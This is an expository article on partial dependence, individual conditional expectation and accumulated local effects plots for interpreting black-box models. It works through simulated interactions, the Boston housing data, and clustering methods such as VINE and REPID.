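# Individual conditional expectation (ICE) and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots for black-box models

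## Black-box models and the partial dependence plot

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots and accumulated local effects (ALE) plots show how a machine learning model's predictions change when one or two of its inputs change. Analysts use them for models that are too complicated to interpret directly, such as random forests and neural networks. An analyst can draw either plot just by running the model on chosen inputs and recording its predictions. Both plots were developed from the partial dependence plot (PDP), which Jerome Friedman introduced in *Greedy Function Approximation* (2001), and each corrects a different flaw in it.

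### From coefficients to black boxes

Supervised learning starts from a table in which each row is an observation, such as a patient, a house, or a day. The columns hold the features, which are the input variables, and the response, which is the variable to predict. A learning algorithm uses the table to produce a fitted model, a function f that turns any set of feature values into a prediction. The prediction may be a quantity, such as a price, or the probability that the observation belongs to some class. After fitting, f no longer changes, and the plots all describe this fixed function.

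In linear regression, f has the form b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, so the effect of each feature can be read from the formula. The coefficient b₁ is the change in the prediction when x₁ rises by one unit and the other features stay constant. It is the same for every observation and every starting value of x₁. Coefficients can still be hard to interpret. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial for the Python library scikit-learn, uses 1985 data on 534 American workers. In the raw data, wages rise with age, but age has a negative coefficient in a linear model of the logarithm of the wage that also includes education and work experience. The two results are compatible because experience rises with age in the raw data, while the coefficient is for a change in age with experience held constant.

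A single decision tree is readable too, because it is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, with a prediction at the end of each path. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, recalled showing a large tree to an audience of Colorado judges as part of a study of delays in criminal trials. One split separated District N, where cases took longer, and Breiman overheard one judge tell another afterwards that the people there had been dragging their feet. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. A random forest replaces the single tree with perhaps 100, each grown with some randomness, and predicts the class chosen by the most trees, or the average of their predictions if the response is a quantity. On a data set of letters, this cut the error rate from 12.4 to 3.4 per cent. Breiman gave forests A+ for prediction and F for interpretability.

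The forest gets an F because no number inside it corresponds to b₁. A feature such as age may appear in hundreds of splits across the forest, at many different thresholds, and most of those splits lie beneath splits on other features. If a person's age goes up by one year, some trees send that person down a new branch and others do not, and which trees do so depends on everything else about the person. The same difficulty applies to boosted trees, the subject of Friedman's paper, which are sums of many small trees, each fitted roughly to the errors that the earlier ones left. In a neural network, the features mix through layers of weights and nonlinear functions, so no single weight represents the effect of one feature. Statisticians call all these models black boxes.

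The effects are still useful to know for practical reasons. Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, imagine a model in which the risk of a cardiac event falls as patients age. Either the model is unreliable or the effect is a surprising discovery, and analysts need to see the curve before they can begin to decide which. Apley and Zhu add that lenders may have to show regulators that a credit model does not penalise applicants for their age or race.

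### Additivity, interaction and the distribution of the other features

An additive model is a sum of functions of single features, for example f = x₁² + 3x₂. The functions can be nonlinear, but moving x₁ from 1 to 2 changes f by the same amount whatever the value of x₂.

Two features interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. In f = x₁x₂, raising x₁ by one unit adds 5 to the prediction when x₂ is 5 and nothing when x₂ is 0. Friedman found an interaction of similar shape in a boosted-tree model that predicted the titanium content of garnets from a collection of 13,317 stones. The predictions hardly depended on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest, and depended on it more as zirconium increased. The dependence on zirconium grew with gallium in the same way.

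The marginal distribution of the other features describes how they vary over the whole data set, while their conditional distribution describes how they vary among observations with a given value of the plotted feature. Suppose a model predicts walking speed from height and weight, and height is the plotted feature. A few adults weigh 48 kilograms, so the marginal distribution of weight includes that value. Almost nobody two metres tall weighs that little, so the conditional distribution of weight at that height gives it almost no probability.

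Extrapolation means asking the model for predictions at combinations of feature values that the data do not contain, such as the walking speed of a two-metre person who weighs 48 kilograms. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives this example with slightly different numbers. A clearer example is the wage data, where age equals years of education plus years of experience plus six in the first five rows, and the averages over all 534 workers fit the same rule to within a hundredth of a year. The age coefficient describes a comparison between workers who differ by one year in age but have the same education and experience, and the data contain almost no such pairs.

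The harm from extrapolation depends on the model. A simple formula of the correct form may still predict well outside the data, as Apley and Zhu point out. A regression tree has no such formula. It returns the value at the end of whichever branch an unusual combination of inputs falls into, and nothing in the training data ensures that this value is accurate for that combination.

### The partial dependence function

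Take one feature of interest, with value x, and write C for all the others. Friedman's partial dependence function is

PD(x) = E[ f(x, C) ],

where the expectation runs over the marginal distribution of C. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so the estimate uses the n observations in the data:

PD(x) ≈ (1/n) · [ f(x, c₁) + f(x, c₂) + … + f(x, cₙ) ].

Here c₁ is the first observation's actual set of other features, c₂ the second's, and so on. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a review for clinical researchers, describes how to compute the plot for age by setting every patient's age to 20, leaving the rest of each record unchanged, and averaging the predictions, then doing the same at 30 and so on up to 80. Joining the averages gives the partial dependence plot. For a categorical feature, such as season, the plot has one bar per category, and for a pair of features it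 is a surface.

A small invented case shows the arithmetic. Let a fitted model predict the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, from its number of rooms and a location score between 0 and 3:

f(rooms, score) = 200 · rooms + 100 · rooms · score.

Each room costs 200 euros, plus 100 euros for every point of the flat's location score. The data set has four flats, and the bigger ones are in better locations. Flat A has one room and a score of 0, flat B two rooms and a score of 1, flat C three rooms and a score of 2, and flat D four rooms and a score of 3. To find the partial dependence on rooms, we give all four flats one room, then two, then three, then four, keeping each flat's location score the same. The predictions for the flats' actual room counts are in bold.

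| Flat (score) | 1 room | 2 rooms | 3 rooms | 4 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0) | **200** | 400 | 600 | 800 |
| B (1) | 300 | **600** | 900 | 1,200 |
| C (2) | 400 | 800 | **1,200** | 1,600 |
| D (3) | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | **2,000** |
| Average = PD | 350 | 700 | 1,050 | 1,400 |

At one room the average is (200 + 300 + 400 + 500) / 4 = 350. The curve is a straight line that rises by 350 euros per room.

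That line is a good summary here, and Friedman showed why. If f is additive in the plotted feature, so that f = g(x) + h(C), the partial dependence function equals g(x) plus a constant, so the plot has the same shape as g. If f is a product, g(x) · h(C), the plot recovers g(x) up to a constant factor. The rent formula is a product, rooms · (200 + 100 · score), and 350 is the average of the second factor over the four flats. For a linear regression, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient, so it shows the same effect as the coefficient.

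Friedman also considered averaging over the conditional distribution, but decided against it. With the four flats, the conditional average at each number of rooms uses only the flat that has that many, which gives the bold figures 200, 600, 1,200 and 2,000. The step from three rooms to four is now 800 euros, although an extra room adds at most 500 to the predicted rent of any of these flats. The rest of the step comes from the bigger flat's better location. Such a curve mixes the effect of the plotted feature with the effects of features that tend to vary with it, even when the model is additive. Averaging over the marginal distribution uses the same location scores at every point of the curve.

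Computing partial dependence can take a long time. Four flats at four values took 16 predictions, but 10,000 observations at 50 values take half a million. Friedman suggested using a subsample when the data set is large, and gave a faster method for trees that needs only the tree itself.

### What the plot describes

Partial dependence, ICE and ALE plots all describe f. The table above is correct about the rent formula whether or not any landlord follows it. Real models can differ greatly from the world, partly because many different models may fit the same data about equally well. Breiman once trained a small neural network 100 times on the same three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. Each gave a different picture, so a plot of one solution would describe only that solution.

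A model can also be accurate for reasons that make it a bad guide to action. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes an algorithm trained to predict deaths among pneumonia patients, which assigned a lower risk to those with asthma. The hospitals admitted asthmatics with pneumonia directly to intensive care, and the better care lowered their death rate. A partial dependence plot of such a model would correctly show the lower risk, but a doctor who sent asthmatics home because of it would endanger them. *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables"* (Zhao, 2024) distinguishes "explaining a machine" from "explaining the real world". The second requires assumptions about how the features causally affect one another, which a plot of f cannot supply.

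### Two weaknesses

Even as a description of f alone, the average can mislead, because it can hide effects that run in opposite directions. If the prediction rises with the feature for half of the observations and falls equally for the other half, the partial dependence plot is a horizontal line, and a reader may conclude that the feature has no effect. Friedman (2001) recommends the plot where the shape of the effect does not depend too strongly on the other features, and proposes checking this by computing the curve separately for a few randomly chosen observations and comparing those curves with the average.

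The other weakness is that setting the feature to the same value for every observation can create combinations that do not occur. Twelve of the sixteen predictions in the rent table are for flats that are not in the data, including a four-room flat in the worst location and a single room in the best. This did no harm there because the formula was given in advance, but a fitted forest's predictions for those flats might be little better than guesses, and they would make up three quarters of the average. scikit-learn's *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* warns about the "absurd data points" that correlated features produce. The problem is common in practice. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, list highly correlated inputs among the characteristics of engineering problems that standard explanation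 methods often struggle with.

ICE plots leave out the averaging and draw one curve for each observation, so for the four flats they would show the four rows of the table. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2014) presented them in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, which appeared as a preprint in 2013 and in a journal in 2015. ALE plots keep a single curve but build it from small changes in the prediction, each averaged only over observations whose own value of the feature is close by. They come from a 2016 preprint by Apley and Zhu, which was published in a journal in 2020.

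## A simulated interaction that an average curve hides

Goldstein and colleagues introduced ICE plots with artificial data, for which the right answer is known in advance. Each of their 1,000 observations has three features, X1, X2 and X3, which are independent random numbers between −1 and 1, with every value in that range equally likely. The response comes from the formula

Y = 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 + 10·X2·1(X3 ≥ 0) + noise.

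The symbol 1(X3 ≥ 0) equals 1 when X3 is zero or more and 0 otherwise, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. X1 has little effect on Y. The term with the coefficient 10 is an interaction between X2 and X3. When X3 is negative, this term is zero and Y falls by 5 for every unit increase in X2. When X3 is zero or more, the slope is −5 + 10, so Y rises by 5.

Goldstein and colleagues then fitted boosted trees to the data, as an analyst who did not know the formula might. They chose the number of trees by cross-validation, which measures prediction error on data left out of the fitting, and allowed each tree enough splits to combine all three features.

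### Why the average is flat

The partial dependence plot for X2 came out almost horizontal, and the formula explains why. With X2 set to x and the noise left out, it gives 0.2·X1 − 5x for an observation with negative X3 and 0.2·X1 + 5x for any other. If p is the share of observations whose X3 is zero or more, the average over the data is

PD(x) = 0.2 · (mean of X1) + (10p − 5) · x.

Since p is about one half, the slope is about zero. It is rarely exactly zero, because in a sample of 1,000 the number of observations with X3 ≥ 0 typically differs from 500 by about 16, which gives a slope of about 0.16, positive or negative. Across the range, the average then changes by about 0.3, while the formula's value for each observation changes by 10.

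Goldstein and colleagues set the plot beside a scatterplot of Y against X2, in which the points gather around two lines that cross in an X. The obvious conclusion from the plot, that X2 hardly matters, is therefore "plainly wrong." A linear regression would also miss the effect, since the best straight line through the X is flat. So would an ALE plot, because it also averages over observations with opposite slopes. The scatterplot reveals the effect because little else affects Y. If twenty other features did, they could easily obscure the X.

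A partial dependence plot can hide an interaction even when the model is accurate. In *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, Liu and Hiabu (2026) simulated the response X1²·X2·(1 + X3) plus a little noise, with three independent features and a mean of −1 for X3. Because 1 + X3 averages zero, the partial dependence on X1 is exactly zero everywhere, even though X1 can change the response a great deal. Liu and Hiabu tuned several kinds of model over 20,000 trials each and refitted them on 100,000 fresh observations. All of them gave nearly flat plots for X1, as an accurate model should.

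### One curve per observation

An ICE curve is the prediction for one observation as one feature varies and its other features stay fixed. In the notation used for partial dependence, where cᵢ stands for the other features of observation i, the curve is

ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ).

The name comes from the fact that a prediction is usually an estimate of the expected response under the condition that the features have certain values. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, call a single curve of this kind a ceteris paribus curve, from the Latin for "other things equal", and an ICE plot a collection of them. To draw the plot:

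1. Choose the feature and a grid of m values across its range.
2. Make m copies of the first observation.
3. Give each copy a different grid value of the feature, and leave its other features alone.
4. Run the model on the copies and join the m predictions with a line.
5. Repeat this for the other observations, and draw all n curves on the same axes.

Suppose two observations from the simulation both have X1 = 0.5, and X3 is −0.4 for the first and 0.4 for the second. Without the noise, the true formula gives 0.1 − 5x for the first and 0.1 + 5x for the second.

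| Value given to X2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First observation (X3 = −0.4) | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.1 | −2.4 | −4.9 |
| Second observation (X3 = 0.4) | −4.9 | −2.4 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The calculation does not use the observations' own values of X2. Those values only determine which point on each curve is the model's prediction for the actual observation. The other points are hypothetical, and when features are correlated, some of them may be extrapolations. In this simulation the features are independent, so every combination in the table could occur.

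The bottom row is the partial dependence of this two-observation data set. The same holds for any data set and any model, because the estimate of partial dependence is by definition the mean of f(x, cᵢ) over the observations:

PD(x) = (1/n) · [ ICE₁(x) + ICE₂(x) + … + ICEₙ(x) ].

At each grid value, the height of the partial dependence curve is the mean height of the ICE curves. Goldstein and colleagues describe the older partial dependence plot as a form of post-processing applied to the ICE curves. For their boosted trees, the partial dependence curve was flat, but the ICE curves formed two groups of roughly straight lines, one rising and one falling.

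An ICE plot requires n · m predictions. Goldstein and colleagues' original algorithm uses every observed value of the feature as the grid, so it makes a million predictions for 1,000 observations. The usual partial dependence calculation makes the same predictions but keeps only the averages, so an analyst who also keeps the individual predictions can draw the ICE curves without making any more.

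Friedman's faster method for trees computes only the average, so scikit-learn can draw ICE curves only with its "brute" method, which can be much slower. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) presents an algorithm for tree ensembles that computed partial dependence on 400,000 rows up to five orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn.

An analyst can also draw fewer curves. *Individual Conditional Expectation Plot Toolbox* (Goldstein, Kapelner and Bleich, 2026) documents an R package with one setting for the fraction of observations and another for the number of grid values. Using a tenth of the simulated observations and 50 grid values reduces the number of predictions to 5,000. A hundred curves are plenty to show two bundles, but the slope of their average would typically be off by about 0.5 rather than 0.16.

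### Parallel curves and interactions

Suppose that the plotted feature does not interact with any other. The model then has the form f = g(x) + h(c), where g is a function of the plotted feature and h a function of all the rest. For two observations i and j, the vertical distance between the ICE curves is

ICEᵢ(x) − ICEⱼ(x) = g(x) + h(cᵢ) − g(x) − h(cⱼ) = h(cᵢ) − h(cⱼ).

The difference does not depend on x, so the distance between the curves is the same across the range. Each curve is g shifted up or down. If two curves have different shapes, f does not have this form, and the plotted feature interacts with another feature. In the table above, the first curve starts 10 above the second and ends 10 below it.

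Conversely, if all possible curves are parallel, the model is additive in the plotted feature. The change in the prediction from some starting value x₀ to x is then the same for every observation, and can be written g(x). Every prediction equals g(x) plus the observation's own prediction at x₀, which depends only on its other features. A real plot can support this conclusion only for the observations and grid values in it.

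ICE curves can show an interaction without crossing. For the four flats whose rent depends on rooms and location, the ICE curves for rooms are straight lines with slopes of 200, 300, 400 and 500 euros per room. The curve for the best location starts 300 euros above the curve for the worst and ends 1,200 euros above it. The average slope has the right sign for every flat, whereas the average slope of zero in the simulation matches no observation's slope.

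Goldstein and colleagues tried the rule on data without an interaction as well. They generated 1,000 observations from Y = X1² + X2 + noise, with the same ranges and noise as before, and fitted a generalised additive model. Such a model is a sum of smooth functions estimated from the data, and theirs had the form

f = f₁(X1) + f₂(X2) + f₃(X1·X2).

The last term, f₃, let the model fit an interaction that the data did not contain. Any substantial f₃ would be a mistake, and the noise could have caused one, since its standard deviation is as large as the whole range of X1². The ICE plot for X1 showed a stack of similar parabolas, so f₃ contributed little. In the true formula, an observation with X2 = −0.5 has the curve x² − 0.5 and one with X2 = 0.5 has x² + 0.5, so the curves are exactly 1 apart everywhere.

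The partial dependence plot could not have shown whether X1 and X2 interact. Because X2 averages zero, the model X1² + X2 + 3·X1·X2 has the same average curve for X1 as X1² + X2, but the slopes of its ICE curves vary with X2.

Fitted curves are never perfectly parallel, so a reader has to decide how much difference to take seriously. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* warns that curves may differ because of noise or overfitting even where patients do not. R-universe's *Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves* notes that shapes can also be hard to compare by eye when the curves start at very different heights. Centred curves remove that difficulty because they all start at zero.

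Whether ICE curves are parallel also depends on the scale of the prediction. A logistic regression is additive in the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. If a feature raises the log-odds by 1, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.73, but a probability of 0.90 becomes only 0.96. The model's ICE curves are therefore parallel in log-odds but not in probabilities, and a plot of probabilities shows an interaction that disappears on the log-odds scale. The R package by Goldstein and colleagues can plot both scales.

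This complicates the reading of many medical examples. In Molnar's chapter *Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, a random forest predicts the probability of cervical cancer. For most women, the predicted probability rises at around age 50, but for a few whose probability is above 0.4 from a young age, it hardly changes. This difference is an interaction in the predicted probability. If those few curves are truly flat, changing the scale would not remove the interaction, because they would stay flat while the others still rose.

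### The same interaction seen from X3

The partial dependence plot for X3 is also flat, even though the sign of X3 determines whether Y rises or falls with X2. By the formula, an observation's curve stays at 0.2·X1 − 5·X2 while X3 is negative, then changes by 10·X2 at zero and stays at 0.2·X1 + 5·X2. With X1 = 0, the curve jumps from −3 to 3 if X2 is 0.6 and drops from 3 to −3 if X2 is −0.6. The average step is 10 times the mean of X2, which is roughly zero.

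Goldstein and colleagues' ICE plot for their boosted trees shows these steps, up for some observations and down for others. They also used a variant called derivative ICE, which estimates the slope of every curve, and found that the slopes differed mainly where X3 is between −0.025 and 0.025. Only about 25 of the 1,000 observations would fall in that range. The same interaction therefore appears in the X2 plot as curves with different slopes across the whole range, and in the X3 plot as curves that are flat except at the threshold.

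A common importance score is the standard deviation of the partial dependence curve, which is also zero when the curve is flat. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, propose taking the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then averaging, so that rising and falling curves no longer cancel. For the true formula, the partial dependence score is about 0.12 for X1 and zero for both X2 and X3, so it ranks the least important feature first. The ICE-based score is also 0.12 for X1, but 2.9 for X2 and 2.5 for X3. Palar and colleagues prove that the partial dependence score never exceeds the ICE-based score when the model is a sum or a product of functions of its features.

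### Finding the other feature

An ICE plot for X2 shows that something reverses the effect of X2, but the curves don't show that it is X3. The plot would look almost the same if the formula had 1(X1 ≥ 0) in place of 1(X3 ≥ 0). Goldstein and colleagues write that X3 acts through interactions with X1 and X2, although the formula contains only the interaction with X2. Their boosted trees may have picked up a slight false interaction between X3 and X1 from the noise, but a reader could not tell it apart from the real one in the plot for X3.

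One remedy is to colour the curves by a second feature, and another is to plot two features together. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) uses the second on nearly the same simulation, in which X2 has a slope of −6 or +6 depending on the sign of X3. A random forest again gave a flat average curve for X2 and ICE curves that spread in both directions, while a partial dependence surface for X2 and X3 showed their interaction. With either remedy, the analyst has to guess the second feature or try them all.

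*REPID* (Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio, 2022) automates the search for interacting features. It shifts each ICE curve so that its mean is zero, which removes differences in height. It then finds the split on another feature that makes the curves within each group as similar as possible, measured by their squared distances from the group's average curve. It repeats this within each group, as in a decision tree, and the features it splits on are the ones that interact with the plotted feature.

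Their test case has two such features of unequal strength. The slope of X2 is −8, plus 8 if X1 is positive, plus 16 if X3, which is either 0 or 1, equals 0. The slopes −8, 0, 8 and 16 occur about equally often. Their average is 4, so the partial dependence plot rises gently, with a slope that matches none of the observations. Since the true curves are straight lines, the squared distances are proportional to the squared differences from the mean slope, which average 80 over the whole data set. Splitting on X1 reduces that average only to 64 within each group, but splitting on X3 reduces it to 16. The method would therefore choose X3 first, and a further split on X1 in each group would reduce the average to zero.

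Plots of two features can fail for the same reason as plots of one. In Liu and Hiabu's example, where the response is X1²·X2·(1 + X3), the partial dependence surface for X1 and X2 is also zero everywhere because it still averages over X3. The surface for X1 and X3 is not flat, since X2 has a mean of −1, but it shows only the average effect across different values of X2. The ICE curves for X1 are parabolas that open upwards when X2·(1 + X3) is positive and downwards when it is negative, so neither X2 nor X3 alone is enough to predict the direction.

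## Boston house prices: centred, derivative and coloured ICE curves

Goldstein and colleagues also tried ICE plots on a well-known real data set, used to predict the median home price of a census tract, a small area used in the US census. The data cover 506 tracts around Boston and have 13 features, including the average number of rooms per home and the crime rate. Prices run from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars, and any higher median is recorded as 50,000. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a random forest and drew ICE curves for a feature called age.

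They describe age as the average age of the homes in a tract, but it is the percentage of owner-occupied homes built before 1940. An age of 60 means that 60 per cent of the tract's owner-occupied homes were built before then.

The data set has since fallen out of favour. One of its columns, B, equals 1000·(Bk − 0.63)², where Bk is the proportion of Black residents. According to Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, the creators of the data built this column on the assumption that racial self-segregation had a positive effect on house prices. The original proportion cannot always be recovered from B, since 0.53 and 0.73 both give 10. Scikit-learn's documentation page *sklearn.datasets.load_boston* adds that the original research did not adequately show the assumption to be valid. The maintainers deprecated the loading function in version 1.0 and removed it in version 1.2. Keras'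 *boston_housing* still supplies the data, with a warning that strongly discourages their use. The plots for age can still illustrate the method, because they describe the fitted forest whether or not B is a sensible feature.

### Centred curves

The partial dependence curve for age was almost flat, perhaps falling slightly. Some of the ICE curves rose, but it was hard to see how many or by how much. Tracts differ greatly in price for reasons unrelated to age, so the curves started at very different heights, and a change of two or three thousand dollars looked small on an axis that covered them all.

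A centred ICE plot, or c-ICE plot, removes the differences in height. The analyst chooses a reference value x* of the feature and subtracts each curve's value at that point:

c-ICEᵢ(x) = f(x, cᵢ) − f(x*, cᵢ).

Every centred curve is zero at x*. Its height at any other x is the change in that observation's prediction when the feature moves from x* to x. If the feature has no interactions, so that f = g(x) + h(c), the term h(cᵢ) cancels and every curve equals g(x) − g(x*). Parallel curves therefore merge into a single curve, and any spread that remains comes from interactions.

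The choice of x* changes how the plot looks. In an invented example with two tracts, as age goes from 20 to 100, the predicted price falls steadily for tract P and rises steadily for tract Q.

| Curve | Age 20 | Age 60 | Age 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, not centred | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Q, not centred | 35 | 37 | 39 |
| P, x* = 20 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Q, x* = 20 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| P, x* = 60 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
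| Q, x* = 60 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| P, x* = 100 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Q, x* = 100 | −4 | −2 | 0 |

The curves fan out to the right when x* is 20, fan out to the left when x* is 100, and cross in the middle when x* is 60. They meet at x* whatever the model is, so a narrow spread near that point is not evidence of a weak interaction there. The largest gap between the curves is 8 when x* is at either end and 4 when it is in the middle.

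Goldstein and colleagues found centred curves easiest to interpret when x* is the minimum or maximum of the feature. If x* is the minimum, the height of a curve at the right-hand edge is the total effect of moving the feature across its whole range. But data are often sparse at the ends. If the forest's prediction at the minimum is 1,000 dollars too high for some tract, the rest of that tract's centred curve is 1,000 dollars too low. Their R package lets the user choose any percentile of the feature as x*. The REPID method instead subtracts each curve's own mean, which makes the result less dependent on any single prediction, but the curves then no longer share a starting point.

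For the Boston forest, with x* at the minimum age, the centred plot clearly showed that predictions rose with age for some tracts and fell for others. The interactions produced differences of up to about 14 per cent of the 45,000-dollar range of prices, or about 6,300 dollars, even though age seemed to have almost no effect on average. Checking whether such differences could be noise requires a separate test.

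Centring also removes the level of each prediction. A random forest predicts averages of the prices in its training data, so it can never predict more than the highest of them, 50,000 dollars. A tract whose prediction is already close to that limit has little room to rise, and its centred curve may be flat for this reason alone. Only the uncentred plot shows how close the prediction is to the limit.

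### Slopes

Centred curves show the accumulated effect of a feature. If two curves separate between ages 65 and 70 and are parallel from then on, the gap between them is still there at 100. A derivative ICE plot, or d-ICE plot, shows where the separation happens. To make one:

1. Compute the ICE curves.
2. Smooth each curve.
3. Estimate the slope of each smoothed curve at every grid value, for example by dividing the change in the prediction between neighbouring grid values by the distance between them.
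4. Draw one line of slopes for each observation.
5. In a panel below, plot the standard deviation of the slopes at each grid value.

Without interactions, all the lines coincide and the standard deviation is zero. For example, in the additive simulation Y = X1² + X2 + noise, the true slope for X1 is 2·X1 for every observation, and the fitted model's d-ICE lines differed little.

Smoothing is necessary because the ICE curve of a random forest is flat except for jumps at the thresholds where the trees split. Without smoothing, a jump of 200 dollars between grid values 0.1 apart would give a slope of 2,000 dollars per percentage point, while the slopes on either side would be zero. Smoothing spreads each jump over a wider interval. Goldstein and colleagues use a method called the supersmoother, and their package also accepts any other slope estimator. The height and width of a peak in the plot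 depend partly on the choice of estimator.

The slopes for age were close to zero for all tracts up to an age value of about 60. Above 60, some were positive and others negative, and their standard deviation was larger. The forest's predictions therefore depend on the share of old homes mainly in tracts where most homes are old, and the direction of the effect there depends on the other features.

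The earlier simulation, in which X3 determines whether Y rises or falls with X2, shows how precisely the method can locate an interaction. The true slopes for X2 are −5 or 5 across the whole range, so their standard deviation is about 5 throughout. The fitted slopes for X3 differed between observations mainly where X3 was between about −0.025 and 0.025, which Goldstein and colleagues call the region of interaction. The jump of 10·X2 at zero has an average slope of 200·X2 when spread over this interval. The standard deviation of that slope across observations is about 115, compared with zero elsewhere. The formula changes at a single point, so the width of the region comes from the fitted trees, the grid and the smoothing.

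### Colouring by a second feature

To find which feature interacts with age, Goldstein and colleagues suggest colouring each curve by the observation's value of a second feature. A categorical feature gets one colour per category, and a continuous feature gets shades from light (low values) to dark (high values).

In the plot for the Boston forest, the curves are red for tracts with more rooms per home than the median and blue for the others. The red curves mostly rise with age and the blue curves mostly fall. Each colour covers about half of the tracts, so the opposing effects largely cancel and the average curve is flat.

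In another example, a random forest predicted diabetes for 332 Pima Indians from seven features. The average log-odds rose with skin thickness on the back of the arm, but the curve was flat for many people with thick skin. The d-ICE slopes differed most just above a thickness of 30. When Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by age, the curves that rose highest belonged mainly to younger people. They also marked each person's actual thickness with a dot, and the dots showed that the large effect of thick skin for these people was an extrapolation.

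The analyst still has to guess the right feature, and with 13 features there are 12 candidates for each plot, or more with different cut-off points. Correlated features make the choice harder. The Boston data also include the percentage of residents of low social status, which tends to be lower where homes have more rooms. Colouring the curves by that column could give a similar picture even if the effect of age in the forest depended only on rooms. The same problem would arise in the simulation if a fourth feature, absent from the formula, had the same sign as X3 for 90 per cent of observations. Colouring the X2 curves by its sign would give about 90 per cent of the rising curves one colour and about 90 per cent of the falling curves the other, so a reader could easily mistake the fourth feature for the cause.

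Colouring by one feature can also miss an interaction among three features. Suppose the prediction rises with X1 when X2 and X3 have the same sign and falls when their signs differ. Half of the curves then rise whether X2 is positive or negative, so colouring by X2 mixes the colours evenly. The same happens with X3. Only a colouring that combines X2 and X3 separates the rising curves from the falling ones.

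### Too many curves

Even the right colour helps little if the curves cover one another. The 506 curves of the Boston data are already crowded, and many data sets are far larger. In *SpICE*, da Silva, Alvarez-Castro and colleagues (2023) modelled the asking prices of 70,817 apartments in Montevideo. They note that the software package h2o draws only ten ICE curves, one for each decile of the response, which they consider too simple. They suggest drawing a stratified sample of curves with partly transparent lines.

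A small sample of curves can miss a minority pattern. If 5 per cent of the curves go in the opposite direction to the rest, a random sample of ten will miss them all about 60 per cent of the time, while a sample of a hundred will do so less than 1 per cent of the time.

Another solution is to group similar curves and draw one average per group. The R package by Goldstein and colleagues shifts every curve to a mean of zero and then applies k-means clustering, with a number of groups that the user chooses. SpICE combines the difference between two curves with the distance between the two apartments, using a weight from 0 (only the curves count) to 1 (only the locations count). Intermediate weights favour groups of neighbouring apartments with similar curves, which the analyst can show on a map.

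### Labelling clusters of curves

A cluster of curves is more useful if the analyst knows which observations are in it. VINE (Britton, 2019), a visualisation tool tested on the Boston data and other datasets, clusters ICE curves by their slopes and then labels each cluster. Britton had tried comparing the curves' heights instead, but the resulting groups looked clearly wrong.

For each cluster, VINE then fits a decision tree with a single split that predicts whether an observation belongs to the cluster. The split becomes the cluster's label, such as "more than six rooms". VINE merges two clusters if their labels use the same feature and direction and their thresholds differ by no more than 5 per cent of the feature's range. The final plot shows the average curve of each cluster beside the partial dependence curve.

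Britton checked the labels against the H-statistic, which measures how far the joint partial dependence of two features departs from the sum of their separate curves. For a boosted-tree model of the Boston data, 64 per cent of the labels named one of the three features that interacted most strongly with the plotted feature. Random choice would have achieved 23 per cent, so the labels are informative.

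VINE forms the clusters before it looks for a way to describe them, so a cluster may have no simple description. The labels can also overlap, because each comes from a separate tree. Herbinger and colleagues applied VINE to the simulation they used to test REPID, where the slope of X2 is −8, 0, 8 or 16 depending on X1 and X3. With two clusters, VINE separated the curves sensibly by X3. With five clusters, which it merged into three, two of the three still mixed curves with clearly different slopes.

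### Splitting the data to make curves alike

REPID searches for the features and the groups together, by choosing splits that make the centred curves in each group more alike. In the same test case, under the true formula, splits on X3 remove 80 per cent of the squared differences between curves and splits on X1 remove the other 20 per cent. For a random forest that Herbinger and colleagues fitted to 500 observations, the figures were 83.5 and 14 per cent. REPID did not split on three other features that had no effect on the response.

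REPID accounted for less of the difference between curves on real data. For a random forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic, it split the curves for age mainly by sex, ticket class and fare. Among men in the middle and lower classes, the predicted chance of survival dropped steeply between infancy and the twenties, while for women in the upper and middle classes it was high at all ages. All the splits together removed 64 per cent of the differences between the curves, and the regional averages did not show the rest.

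REPID gives each plotted feature its own set of regions, which is confusing when an analyst studies several features. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) generalises REPID to GADGET, which adds up the differences between curves for several features and looks for one set of regions that reduces the total.

The first example has three independent features between −1 and 1. The response is 3·X1 + X3 when X3 is positive and −3·X1 + X3 otherwise, plus noise. By this formula, half of the mean-centred curves for X1 are 3x and the other half are −3x, so their average is zero everywhere. Each curve's squared distance from the average is 9 at x = 1 and 2.25 at x = 0.5, with a mean of 3 over the range. The table shows the results of some candidate splits.

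| Split | Slopes below the split | Slopes above the split | Mean squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2 at 0 | half −3, half 3 | half −3, half 3 | 3 |
| X3 at 0.5 | two thirds −3, one third 3 | all 3 | 2 |
| X3 at 0 | all −3 | all 3 | 0 |

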